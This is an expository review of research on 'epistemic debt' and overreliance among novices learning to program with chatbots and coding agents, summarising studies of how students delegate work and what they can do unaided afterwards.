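# Epistemic debt in learning to program with chatbots: how overreliance arises and whether requiring explanations reduces it

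## What epistemic debt is and why effort matters for learning

In learning to program, epistemic debt is the gap between the working code a learner has produced with an AI model and the learner's understanding of that code. Suppose a student in a first programming course asks a chatbot for a function that averages a list of numbers. The chatbot returns two lines of Python that add up the numbers and divide the total by how many there are. The student tries it on 4, 6 and 8, gets 6, and hands it in. Later the program passes the function an empty list and crashes, because the list's length is zero and the function tries to divide by it. One extra line would prevent the crash, but the student can't explain why it happens and so doesn't know where to put that line.

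The word "debt" comes from software engineering. In 1992, the programmer Ward Cunningham used it as a metaphor for the extra work that results later from shipping code before it is in good shape, which engineers now call technical debt. Technical debt is a property of the code: a clumsy averaging function has it no matter who wrote the function, and a cleaner version removes it. Epistemic debt is a gap in a person's understanding, so it can remain even when the code improves. If the student pastes the error message into the chatbot and gets back a function that handles empty lists, the code is better, but the student understands it no better than before. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, makes the same point about companies whose engineers can't explain their own systems. Changing the code doesn't reduce epistemic debt, and the easiest change, having the model write the code again,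 adds to it.

### Where the term comes from

The term "epistemic debt" originated in manufacturing. In *Epistemic Debt*, Ionescu, Schlund and Schmidbauer (2020) used it for the long-term cost of rework, such as redesigning or replacing equipment, that a manufacturer bears because it doesn't understand the inner workings of the software its production depends on.

By 2026 the term's meaning had shifted from a cost to a gap in an individual programmer's understanding. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) applied it to novices whose code comes from a model, and defined it as the widening gap between a system's complexity and the developer's grasp of it. Sankaranarayanan also contrasts technical debt, as a conscious trade of quality for speed, with epistemic debt, which builds up unseen. But plenty of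 technical debt is accidental too, as Ginac points out, so it is better to distinguish the two by whether the debt lies in the code or in the programmer's understanding.

Novices build up epistemic debt fastest through vibe coding, a term coined in February 2025 by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Vibe coders describe the program they want in plain language and let a model write it. They may never read the code closely. They accept the program if it seems to work and otherwise ask the model to fix it.

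The missing understanding is what the computer scientist Peter Naur, in the 1980s, called a program's "theory", the knowledge in its programmers' heads that lets them explain what the program does, change it and find out why it fails. Naur argued that this theory is the essential content of a program and that the program's text doesn't contain it. An experienced engineer may have had such a theory and let it go out of date while a model changed the code, which Ginac calls "divergence". Ginac uses "non-construction" for people who never formed a theory. The student with the averaging function is one of them, and so has nothing to refresh or recall.

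Cognitive debt often means something different from epistemic debt. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used the term in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study of essay writing. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no tools over three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which the chatbot users wrote without it and the no-tools group wrote with it. The chatbot group showed the weakest brain connectivity and struggled to quote their own essays. The debt in this study is a decline in mental engagement, whereas epistemic debt concerns how well people understand a program. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of its results. Eighteen people is also very few for the fourth session, which bears most on lasting effects.

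Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" in yet another sense, to mean the erosion of shared understanding. Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, taught a course in which student teams built software products. In week eight, one team found that simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them further, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. For Storey, this debt belongs to the team or the project, and in LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026), Storey holds that there is no "my cognitive debt". The usage was still settling, as only a few months earlier Storey had located the debt in "the brains of the developers", in a post that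 the developer Simon Willison (2026) excerpted.

Later work has again applied cognitive debt to the individual. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, define it as a person's insufficient comprehension of a software system for performing a specific task, which is essentially epistemic debt. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts and other practitioner sources and describe the concept as loosely defined and closely related to "competence debt" and "comprehension debt". They also note that long before chatbots, programmers copied snippets and imported libraries they couldn't explain, and that incomplete understanding is not a problem if it is enough for the work. For a learner, the work is roughly the syllabus, so a student in week three has epistemic debt if they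 can't explain the division, but not if they can't explain how Python stores a list in memory.

### Performance and learning

The student in the example did well on the exercise but may have learned almost nothing from it. Psychologists have long distinguished performance, which is what a person can do during practice with whatever help is available, from learning, which is the change that lasts after a delay and under different conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts this in symbols. Y is the immediate output, here the function. K₀ and K₁ are what the learner can do without the tool before and after a period of using it, so learning is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. A better model raises Y at once, because the learner and the model produce Y together, but K₁ may be no higher than K₀. Conversely, a learner can be hesitant and make many mistakes during practice yet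 learn a good deal from it.

The split between immediate performance and later memory predates chatbots. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which relying on an external aid improved people's immediate performance but worsened their results on a surprise memory test afterwards. When participants knew the test was coming and had to use the aid, the loss almost vanished. So the loss depended on what people were trying to do while they used the aid.

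In *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Network for Quality Digital Education, 2026), Jason Lodge and Leslie Loble call the split a performance paradox. They use it to explain why some reviews find that AI helps learning while some trials find harm, arguing that the favourable studies measured performance. This explains only part of the disagreement, because Fan cites a proctored trial in which access to an assistant raised scores on an unaided test.

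### Load, offloading and outsourcing

Designers of teaching tools who want learners to do more of the work often justify this with cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller set out in 1988. According to the theory, working memory can handle only a few new items at once, perhaps four, while long-term memory has no practical limit. Learning means building schemas, which are organised structures of knowledge in long-term memory that a person can use as a unit.

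The familiar version of the theory has three kinds of load. Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the material. For the averaging function, the learner has to understand that an average is a total divided by a count, and that a count can be zero. Extraneous load is unnecessary effort caused by the teaching or the tools, such as a badly worded exercise or an editor that won't start. Germane load is the effort of turning the material into a schema, such as "before dividing, check what the divisor can be".

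Discussions of the theory now usually include the psychologist Paul Kirschner's distinction between cognitive offloading and cognitive outsourcing. In *Offloading? No Outsourcing!*, he objects to colleagues who describe AI as a tool for offloading. Someone who writes down the intermediate steps of a maths problem is offloading, because the paper holds the numbers while the person keeps thinking. Asking a model to write code hands over the reasoning as well, which Kirschner calls outsourcing. The person gets the result but misses the practice that builds skill.

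Sankaranarayanan connects the two ideas by arguing that offloading removes extraneous load, while outsourcing removes intrinsic load too. A learner who never works through the intrinsic load has nothing to build a schema from. Lodge and Loble make the same distinction but call the two beneficial and detrimental offloading. Kirschner's essay doesn't distinguish kinds of load, so the link to them comes from Sankaranarayanan and from Lodge and Loble.

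Kirschner's distinction between cognitive offloading and outsourcing is also unclear. Calculators appear among the tools that leave the thinking to their user and, a few lines later, among the examples of outsourcing. Both classifications can be right, because whether a calculator takes over thinking that matters depends on whether the person is there to learn arithmetic. Similarly, in programming, Sankaranarayanan counts confusing syntax as extraneous load, which is fair for somebody studying algorithms but wrong for somebody in the second week of Python, who is there to learn the syntax. Workable definitions therefore depend on the learning goal. In cognitive offloading, the learner gives a tool the incidental effort of a task and keeps the thinking that is to be learned, while in cognitive outsourcing the learner gives the tool that thinking.

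### Explaining, generating and struggling

Self-explanation means working out and stating for oneself why a step, or a piece of code, works. In the 1989 study usually cited for it, Michelene Chi and colleagues observed students learning from worked physics examples. Those who later solved problems well had explained the steps to themselves much more as they studied. Sankaranarayanan cites this as a demonstration that explaining produces deeper learning than passive study, but the 1989 study cannot show that on its own, because the students chose how much to explain and abler students may explain more. A 1994 study by Chi and other colleagues provides better support. It prompted school pupils to explain a biology text as they read it, and they learned more than others who read the text twice.

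A related finding, the generation effect, is that people remember what they have produced better than what they have only read. Lodge and Loble cite a 2025 classroom study by Duplice, in which students who had to produce a vocabulary word from a cue retained it better than students who reviewed it passively. Robert Bjork's broader idea of desirable difficulties covers both findings. It holds that conditions that make practice feel harder, such as recalling something from memory or correcting one's own errors, often make learning more durable. On this account, much of the student's learning would have come from the ten minutes they might have spent wondering what to divide by.

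Learning a vocabulary word is very different from writing a program, however, and a difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which directive feedback roughly tripled the odds of a revision compared with purely reflective prompts. Novices who got only the reflective prompts often failed to act on them. Revising isn't the same as learning, so the trial doesn't show which group understood more, but students are unlikely to learn much from a prompt they don't act on.

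The three types of load are less settled than their constant use suggests. In 2025 Kalyuga and Plass, whom Lodge and Loble follow, dropped germane load as a separate type and counted the effort of building schemas as intrinsic load. They also made the learner's goal central to the theory. Students who give the same exercise to the same chatbot can do quite different work depending on whether they want to finish or to understand, which fits what Grinschgl and colleagues found.

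Measuring the loads separately is harder still. Researchers often ask learners to rate how much effort a task took, but a high rating can come from a deep idea or a bad worksheet, and learners may not be able to tell which. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, most participants who had to explain code before using it initially called the requirement annoying or an obstacle. To them it was extraneous load, though it was meant to produce germane load. Sankaranarayanan also writes that germane load fell effectively to zero among participants with unrestricted use, meaning a coding assistant that gives complete solutions on request, but the experiment logged how participants spent their time, not their load. The labels also risk becoming circular if effort is counted as germane after the fact when it ends in learning and as extraneous when it doesn't. The practical prediction doesn't depend on them.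 Learners who skip the thinking that an exercise exists to train should do worse at that thinking later, and an unassisted test, one taken without the model, can check whether they do.

### The assigned interface and the thinking actually done

A teacher can decide whether students get a chatbot that gives answers or one that gives only hints, but that doesn't determine how they use it. Fan distinguishes the assigned condition, here the type of chatbot, from the realized allocation of cognitive work, which is how much of the planning, writing, monitoring, checking and correcting the learner actually does. A student with a hints-only tutor can click through hints until they add up to the answer, while one with unrestricted use can question the averaging function line by line until it makes sense.

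LeadDev describes two interns at the company Infobip who both used AI daily and turned to it first when they got stuck. One asked follow-up questions and could explain everything the model had produced, while the other accepted the output with minimal review. Infobip recorded three points of growth for the intern who asked questions, the highest in the group, and none for the other. Asking questions may not have caused the growth, because the interns chose how to work, and the one who asked questions may have been more curious or better prepared to begin with.

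Larger studies have the same problem. Three of the experiments that Fan reviews randomly assigned the kind of help or feedback people got. Others randomly assigned access to AI and then recorded how people used it. None randomly assigned the thinking itself, and it is hard to see how one could. An experiment can therefore show that learners do better unassisted after using a tutor that gives hints than after using one that gives answers. But the evidence that they do better because they think more is usually observational, and stronger students may be more likely to adopt the better habits in the first place.

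### Before the question or before the code

Explanation-first requirements are meant to shift that share of the thinking through the interface. Learners must write something in their own words either before the model answers or before they can use its code, and the work they have to do differs between the two cases.

In the pre-query form, the learner states a goal, an attempt or a specific difficulty before sending the question. For the averaging function, the learner might write, "I want to add up the numbers and divide by how many there are, but I don't know what to return if the list is empty." No code exists yet, so the learner has to think about the problem, and a learner who considers the empty list has already found the bug. The closest theoretical support is the generation effect.

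An explanation gate blocks the code a model has written until the learner's explanation of it passes. Sankaranarayanan built one in which a second model judges the explanation. The learner reads a finished solution and must explain, for example, why it divides by the length of the list and what happens when the length is zero. This is much closer to what Chi's students did with worked examples.

Writers often cite studies of one form to support the other, but the results may not carry over. A student can state a goal well and then paste in the answer without reading it, while another can pass a gate by giving a good explanation of a solution they couldn't have planned.

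## How learners come to hand their programming work to a chatbot

The student who submitted the averaging function could have got there through small decisions that each saved some effort. They may have asked the chatbot before trying anything, pasted in the exercise, copied out the code without reading it, and gone back with the error message when the function crashed. The next exercise would then have assumed things they hadn't learned, giving them more reason to ask again. This is overreliance, which means leaving the model to do work that the learner needed to do in order to learn, or accepting its output without being able to judge it. The evidence for this sequence is pieced together from different courses and chatbots, and it is much stronger for the early steps than for the claim that learners delegate more and more.

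### Asking before trying

In *TutorTrace*, Barron, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded what students in two introductory Python courses did before they asked an AI tutor for help. Each of the 480 students had 10 or 15 minutes for one short task, in an editor that logged their typing, test runs and messages. The researchers sorted 152 of those who asked for help by what they had done before their first message. The 31 "Cold Start" learners had neither edited nor run any code, the 100 "Oriented" learners had made a moderate attempt, and the 21 "Struggling" learners had worked longer, with about four test runs and two or three errors each.

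The researchers also classified messages as guided or dependent. A guided message names a specific goal, concept or problem, while a dependent one leaves the model to work out what is wrong or what to do next. Pasting in code without a question and telling the tutor to finish the task both count as dependent. Of the labelled first messages from Cold Start learners, 96.7% were dependent, compared with 30.9% for Oriented learners and 28.6% for Struggling learners.

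That gap is huge, but it rests on only 30 Cold Start messages, and a model labelled the messages, with good but imperfect agreement with two human raters. The gap is also partly to be expected, because learners who have written no code have no error to ask about and so have fewer specific questions available, though they could still have asked how list slicing works. They waited 72 seconds on average before asking, so they may have read the task and thought about it first. 97% of them finished the task, compared with 67% of the Struggling learners. Some probably found it easy, but whatever the reason, nothing in the session gave them cause to work differently.

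Only a fifth of the learners in this sample asked for help before attempting the exercise, and their tutor was instructed to withhold solutions. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, studied people with unrestricted use of ChatGPT and counted their solution requests, meaning messages that ask the model for code or an answer to the exercise. Participants could copy and paste in only one of the two laboratory experiments, and in that one 42% of solution requests came before any attempt at the exercise. This is a share of messages rather than people, so it isn't directly comparable with the fifth, but it suggests that asking first is common when a full answer is available.

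### Pasting the task in and the code out

Pasting in the exercise is the quickest way to ask a chatbot for help. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,709 prompts from 110 students in an undergraduate artificial intelligence course whose teachers encouraged them to use a chatbot freely. About 23% of the prompts contained pasted assignment text. The researchers classed 57% of all prompts as delegation because they gave the model a task, code or results without asking a question or reporting an error.

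The delegation category is broad. Some assignments told students to use the chatbot for chores such as formatting results, so part of that 57% is harmless cognitive offloading. This may be why the share of delegating prompts didn't predict students' grades. A larger share of pasted assignment text, however, was associated with lower grades. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were also more likely to paste an assignment, get a solution and paste again, but this pattern was rare, making up 0.7% of the three-step sequences in their chats and 0.2% in the top quarter's. Students who find a course hard may well paste more, so these results don't establish that pasting lowered grades.

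*RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what students asked a chatbot and what they did with its answers. The 91 participants, from a university web-programming course, spent 20 minutes building a to-do list in Vue.js, a framework for interactive web pages, with a chatbot beside the editor. The researchers divided 79 usable chat logs into 427 segments, each about one concept, and rated the student's engagement in asking and in using the answer as passive, active or constructive. Copying the instructions into the chat counted as passive asking, asking what a particular function does as active, and asking for a hint instead of the answer as constructive. Pasting the chatbot's code or retyping it character by character counted as passive use.

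In 44% of the segments, students were passive both in prompting the tool and in using the code it returned. In 46 segments, they pasted in the instructions and then pasted the returned code directly into their work. Copying was probably more common than this, because the researchers left out another 11 logs in which students had pasted code from somewhere else, presumably a general-purpose chatbot.

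Students were also about as passive with concepts they had missed on a pre-test as with concepts they already knew. If they had been delegating strategically, they would have practised the concepts they had missed and let the chatbot write what they could already write themselves. Jin and colleagues suggest that students may not have known where their gaps were, or may not have had a better way to work on them.

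Students who paste code may still have read it, so studies of vibe coding offer better evidence on reading. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), students were eager to test the running prototype but rarely worked with the code. Those with more programming experience were still willing to open the code when they had to, which complete beginners might not be able to do. *Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split in an earlier study, where advanced students reviewed and amended code more often, while inexperienced students relied on prompts and wrote vaguer ones. Testing is a sensible way to check whether a program works, but a passed test, like the averaging function's on 4, 6 and 8, is little evidence that the student understands the code.

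### Coming back with the error

Logs from an ordinary beginners' course are more encouraging about what learners first ask a chatbot to do. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective*, studied 71 students at a Japanese university who had used the course's GPT-4o chatbot at least five times. Of their 1,290 prompts about specific Python tasks, only 8.5% gave a problem description and asked for code. Debugging accounted for 67%, including the 33.8% that asked what an error message meant. Only 1.6% asked why working code worked or how to improve it.

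Asking about an error in one's own code is a normal part of learning to program, and more than half of the sessions consisted of a single message. The problem arose in longer sessions, where students who had asked about an error were more likely than chance to ask about an error again in their next message, and seldom asked about a concept. In 80 of the 635 sessions, students sent three or more debugging prompts in a row. They needed an average of 11.9 code submissions in those sessions, compared with 4.8 in sessions with one prompt. Harder tasks don't seem to explain the difference, since it appeared on both easier and harder tasks, though a student can be badly stuck on an easy task.

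Task scores didn't differ between these patterns. Students could resubmit until their code passed, and they eventually solved the task 98% of the time. So a student who understood the error got much the same mark as one who kept sending it back until it went away.

In Barron and colleagues' logs, learners neither edited nor ran any code in 46% of the gaps between their messages, so they wrote again without having tried anything from the previous answer. Some of those gaps must be ordinary conversation, because the tutor was designed to reply with questions, and learners could answer those without touching the code.

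### From one task to the next

Within a session, learners who start delegating tend to continue. In Jin and colleagues' data, the most frequent transition was from one fully passive segment to another (102 times), and students moved from passive to more engaged patterns less often than chance would predict. With Barron and colleagues' groups combined, about 44% of labelled first messages were dependent, compared with about 70% of later ones. This suggests that dependence increases, but learners who sent many messages count several times in the later figure, so individual learners may not have become more dependent.

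Evidence from a whole semester points the other way, if anything. *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) classified 962 prompts that 105 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney had recorded in AI journals. It classed 15.8% as pure delegation, meaning the student forwarded the task and added nothing. About two-thirds of the variation in how much students contributed was within students, so the same person might frame a design problem carefully one week and paste in a brief the next. The number of recorded prompts also fell, from 187 in week 4 to between 58 and 75 a week from week 8. But students chose what to record, and the course used a low-code tool and didn't teach programming as such, so 15.8% is probably a low estimate for a coding course.

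To show that delegation leads to more delegation, researchers also need evidence that handing over one exercise makes the next one harder. Lehmann and colleagues looked for this effect in two graduate Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. The 113 students had three days for each homework assignment and could submit as often as they liked. After excluding unattempted questions, the researchers had 6,594 answers.

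The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each student's final code resembled ChatGPT's. They gave ChatGPT every homework question 50 times, compared the student's code with each of the 50 solutions character by character, and kept the score of the closest match. Scores run from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical code. A high score makes it more likely that the student used ChatGPT but doesn't prove it, because two people who know the standard way to average a list will write almost the same line.

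Without its control variables, their model is roughly:

grade on this question = β₁ × similarity on this question + β₂ × total similarity on all earlier questions

The coefficient β₂ estimates the effect of past ChatGPT use on present performance. The model also controls for each student's general level, each question's difficulty, and similarity to classmates' code, in case students copied from one another. In this version, submitting code identical to ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on the current question and 0.02 lower on each later question, on a scale from 0 to 1.

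ChatGPT's solutions were mostly correct, so a student who solved a question unaided would also resemble ChatGPT more than one who got it wrong. To address this, the researchers used ChatGPT's outages as an instrument, meaning something that affects students' grades only by changing how much they use the tool. When an outage happens has nothing to do with a student's ability. From OpenAI's status page, the researchers calculated how many seconds of outage fell between each student's first and last submission to a question. They then estimated the effect using only the differences in similarity that outages could predict. Slower students run into more outages, so the researchers also controlled for time taken.

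With the instrument, the benefit on the current question was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the loss on later questions grew to 0.06. The model therefore predicts that a student who hands in one answer identical to ChatGPT's, instead of one with nothing in common with it, will score 6 percentage points lower on each later question. Differences in similarity were usually much smaller, about 0.14 around an average of 0.42, and a rise of 0.14 on one question would lower later grades by less than 0.01. Taken literally, the estimate also implies that ten identical answers would lower the grade on every later question by 0.6, which is hard to square with an average homework grade of 0.95, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

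Also, the later grades came from homework that students did with ChatGPT still available. A student who had fallen behind could have hidden it by asking ChatGPT again, so the model's estimate of the loss may be too low.

### What changed when pasting worked

In two laboratory experiments in June 2024, Lehmann and colleagues controlled who could use ChatGPT. Participants at a German university, about four in five of whom had never programmed in Python, took a 20-question test, worked through a 45-minute lesson and then took a similar test. The lesson had 24 parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. The researchers randomly gave some participants ChatGPT during the lesson, but nobody had it during the tests. Everyone received 10 euros plus one euro for each question they solved on the final test, so they had a reason to learn.

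During the first experiment, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's software was accidentally blocking copy and paste. Participants who wanted ChatGPT to solve an exercise had to type the exercise into ChatGPT and then retype the answer, and several made mistakes doing so. Three weeks later, the researchers repeated the experiment with pasting enabled.

| | Pasting blocked (107 people) | Pasting enabled (69 people) |
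|---|---|---|
| Messages per person with ChatGPT | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Solution requests, share of messages | 42% | 64% |
| Explanation requests, share of messages | 31% | 18% |
| Exercises solved in the lesson, with and without ChatGPT | 16.3 and 15.1 | 18.0 and 14.3 |
| Gain from first test to last, with and without ChatGPT | 5.4 and 4.8 | 5.0 and 4.2 |

Access to ChatGPT had no significant effect on overall learning, the main pre-registered outcome, in either experiment. The experiments had 107 and 69 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The effect also varied between people, with those who scored higher on the first test benefiting more from access.

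The comparison between the two experiments is more interesting, but the researchers report it as exploratory. They didn't randomly assign people to the blocked or the enabled version. The comparison is still fairly credible because both groups came from the same pool and the participants without ChatGPT performed similarly in both experiments.

Learners with ChatGPT sent about three more solution requests each when they could paste. The number of explanation requests, which ask the model to explain a concept, an error or a piece of code, hardly changed, so their share of all requests fell. Learners who could paste completed 1.7 more exercises than those who couldn't. But among learners who had got equally far, those who could paste solved 1.4 fewer questions on the final test. Lehmann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how many topics learners cover and how well they understand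 each. The two effects cancelled out, so total test scores were about the same.

Learners who got "equally far" had not necessarily practised the same amount, because an exercise counted as solved whoever had written the code. Someone who did 16 exercises alone has practised more than someone who did ten and pasted six, and would probably score higher. The difference of 1.4 questions is therefore due, at least in part, to the practice that learners missed by pasting.

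The researchers also compared individuals by what they asked for. Among participants who had made equal progress, each additional request for a solution was associated with about 0.3 fewer correct answers on the final test, and each additional request for an explanation with about 0.25 more. Explanation requests were unrelated to the total score, perhaps because making them leaves less time for further exercises. Participants chose what to ask, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one on pasting.

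The trade-off may explain why the field study found harm while the experiments found no overall effect. In the experiments, learners had 45 minutes to cover 24 parts and were tested on all of them, so getting further had some benefit. A student with three days for a homework assignment has time to finish it anyway, so working faster does little to offset the loss of understanding.

### Why learners delegate

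The accident with the laboratory computers is the best evidence that small inconveniences matter. Retyping a short exercise takes perhaps a minute, but when learners no longer had to do it, they asked for solutions much more often and for explanations as often as before. This also suggests that many learners prefer a solution to an explanation when both are equally easy to get.

Lehmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to effort now and too little to benefits later. Two participants wrote afterwards that they hadn't learned anything because they relied on ChatGPT too much, which sounds like regret over a lapse of self-control. The researchers think it less likely that people ask for solutions because they expect to learn more by covering more topics, but the experiment doesn't rule this out. Covering more of the lesson was a reasonable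 way to prepare for the test, and the people who did so scored no worse overall.

Students often cite deadlines and grades as their reasons for handing work to a chatbot. Kapoor, Denny, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, gave students in a large introductory course an AI teaching assistant that offered hints and guidance but no solutions unless they switched off its guardrails. Half of the 885 students did so on at least one of three problems, and 14% did so on all three, according to Barron and colleagues' account of the study. The main reasons students gave were help with solving the problem, time pressure, weak self-regulation and curiosity.

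The Sydney journals give less clear evidence that time pressure leads students to delegate. When Shakiba and Chaffey treated every prompt as independent, delegation seemed to rise in deadline weeks, but the rise didn't hold up once they accounted for many prompts coming from the same students. Participants in the laboratory had no grade at stake and couldn't leave early, yet they asked for solutions before trying. Deadlines probably make delegation worse for some students, but students also delegate without them.

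Chatbots' default behaviour also makes it possible to hand over a whole exercise. A general-purpose chatbot usually answers a pasted exercise with complete code, and a student who wants only a hint has to say so. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), five instructors argued that guided answers should be the default for programming quizzes, so that students wouldn't have to opt in to a study mode. But a default applies to only one tool. A physics instructor who built a question-asking tutor for about fifteen students reports in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) that it was excellent for those willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". The passive habits in Barron's and Jin's logs also developed with chatbots instructed not to give everything away, so full answers by default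 can't be the only reason students try to hand over their work.

A less discussed explanation is that many beginners don't know what to ask. In Jin and colleagues' study, 17 of 91 students said they had trouble deciding what to ask or how to word it. A single step of the to-do list could involve several unfamiliar ideas, and students who couldn't separate them asked broad questions and got more code than they wanted. One student described "wording challenges" in trying to stop the chatbot from revealing the answer. Shakiba and Chaffey similarly found that first-year students rarely set constraints on what the AI should produce, which they attributed to a lack of knowledge.

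Most of Jin and colleagues' students said they were wary of relying on AI and tried to limit it, and only two reported having no strategy. Their self-rated motivation and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, didn't predict how actively they asked questions or used the answers. Self-ratings are noisy, but this result and the large week-to-week variation in Sydney make it hard to attribute overreliance to a lazy type of student. The best-supported explanations are that asking takes little effort and that framing a question is difficult. These reinforce each other, because pasting the exercise takes the least effort and is the only message students can send without identifying what they don't know.

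### Coding agents

Coding agents make it even easier to hand over the work. A coding agent is a model that works directly on a project's files. The student describes a change and the agent makes it, often running the program and correcting errors by itself. The student no longer has to copy out the code and may never see the error message.

University courses have begun to use coding agents. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) covers 23 courses, nine of which name specific tools in their public materials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most common, followed by Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a 48-student elective in which using agents is compulsory. For their first assignment, pairs of students had a week to build an application, working from a specification to a plan to a list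 of tasks. Agents wrote the specification as well as the code. Writing a specification means deciding what the program should do, such as what it should return for an empty list, so an agent can take over even the thinking that goes into a good question. The course still holds students responsible for the result, and its later project ends in an individual oral defence.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents affect students' understanding of their code. The researchers randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant with one of two assistants. One, an agent, edited the student's files and let them accept or reject each change. The other, a chatbot, couldn't see the student's code and gave only syntax help and generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.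 The students didn't know they would have to answer questions about their code afterward.

Agent users sent half as many prompts (about six versus twelve) and built a more accurate game in less time. They then scored much lower (by more than 0.8 standard deviations) on questions about what their own code contained and how it behaved. When everyone had to add features with only the limited chatbot, the agent users did slightly better, but this was because they started from better code. Among students whose first version was equally accurate, the agent users did worse.

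The experiment compared the agent with a limited chatbot, so it doesn't show how much worse an agent is than an ordinary chatbot that writes whole functions. The participants weren't beginners, with more than five years of programming experience on average. Some habits from the chat logs also appeared here. Agent users who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically understood their code less well than other agent users. This is only a correlation, and less interested or less able students may have worked that way from the start.

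Students preferred the agents even though they reported understanding less, because the agents were quick and easy to use. Students who scored higher on a background quiz built more accurate games with the limited chatbot. Quiz scores had no clear relation to game accuracy with the agent, but students who scored lower still understood their code less.

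## What learners can do once the chatbot is taken away

To find out what learners can do without a chatbot, researchers give one to some learners but not others, have both groups work on the same task, and then test everyone without assistance. Learners who had the chatbot have sometimes done much worse on the test than those who didn't, sometimes about the same, and occasionally better.

### Learning a new library

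Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report one of the clearest losses. They recruited 52 Python programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers, who had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on one job while another waits, for instance for a file to download. They randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions on request. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web.

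Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks: a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and said a quiz would follow. The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points in total and covered seven Trio concepts. Participants had to find bugs, read code and answer conceptual questions, but they didn't have to write code, because the researchers didn't want to penalise syntax errors.

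The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = .01). They finished in about 23 minutes, compared with about 25 for the group without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The group without AI scored higher even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task and so covered less of the material. All the AI users finished that task.

Shen and Tamkin describe the AI group's score as 17% lower, but the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4 percentage points. A summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, a gap of 17 percentage points. However, the same summary describes a chart in which the second average is about 65%, which fits the 4.15-point gap much better. Whichever average is right, the "17%" is a share of the marks available, and the AI group earned about a quarter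 fewer marks than the other group.

The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread). If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. With only 26 people in each group, the effect size could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1.3.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but the recordings suggest a reason for the pattern. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, while the median AI user ran into one. Some errors were typos, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as leaving out the keyword that makes the program wait for a function to finish. The quiz covered that idea, so participants who had fixed the error had already practised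 it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly assign errors, so the experiment can't show that running into more of them caused the higher scores.

Nine of the AI users pasted in the assistant's code, nine retyped it, four did some of both, and four mostly wrote their own. Those who retyped code scored no better than those who pasted it. In Lehmann and colleagues' laboratory study, learners who had to retype code asked for fewer solutions. Both results would make sense if retyping teaches little by itself and helps only when the inconvenience changes what learners ask for.

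### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
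| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The patterns cover 24 of the 26 AI users. Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the three lowest-scoring patterns averaged about 33%, and the other 12 averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. Asking for explanations may cancel out the harm, but these averages are not enough to establish that. The generation-then-comprehension users seem especially relevant to explanation gates because they worked almost exactly like the delegators but then asked questions about the code.

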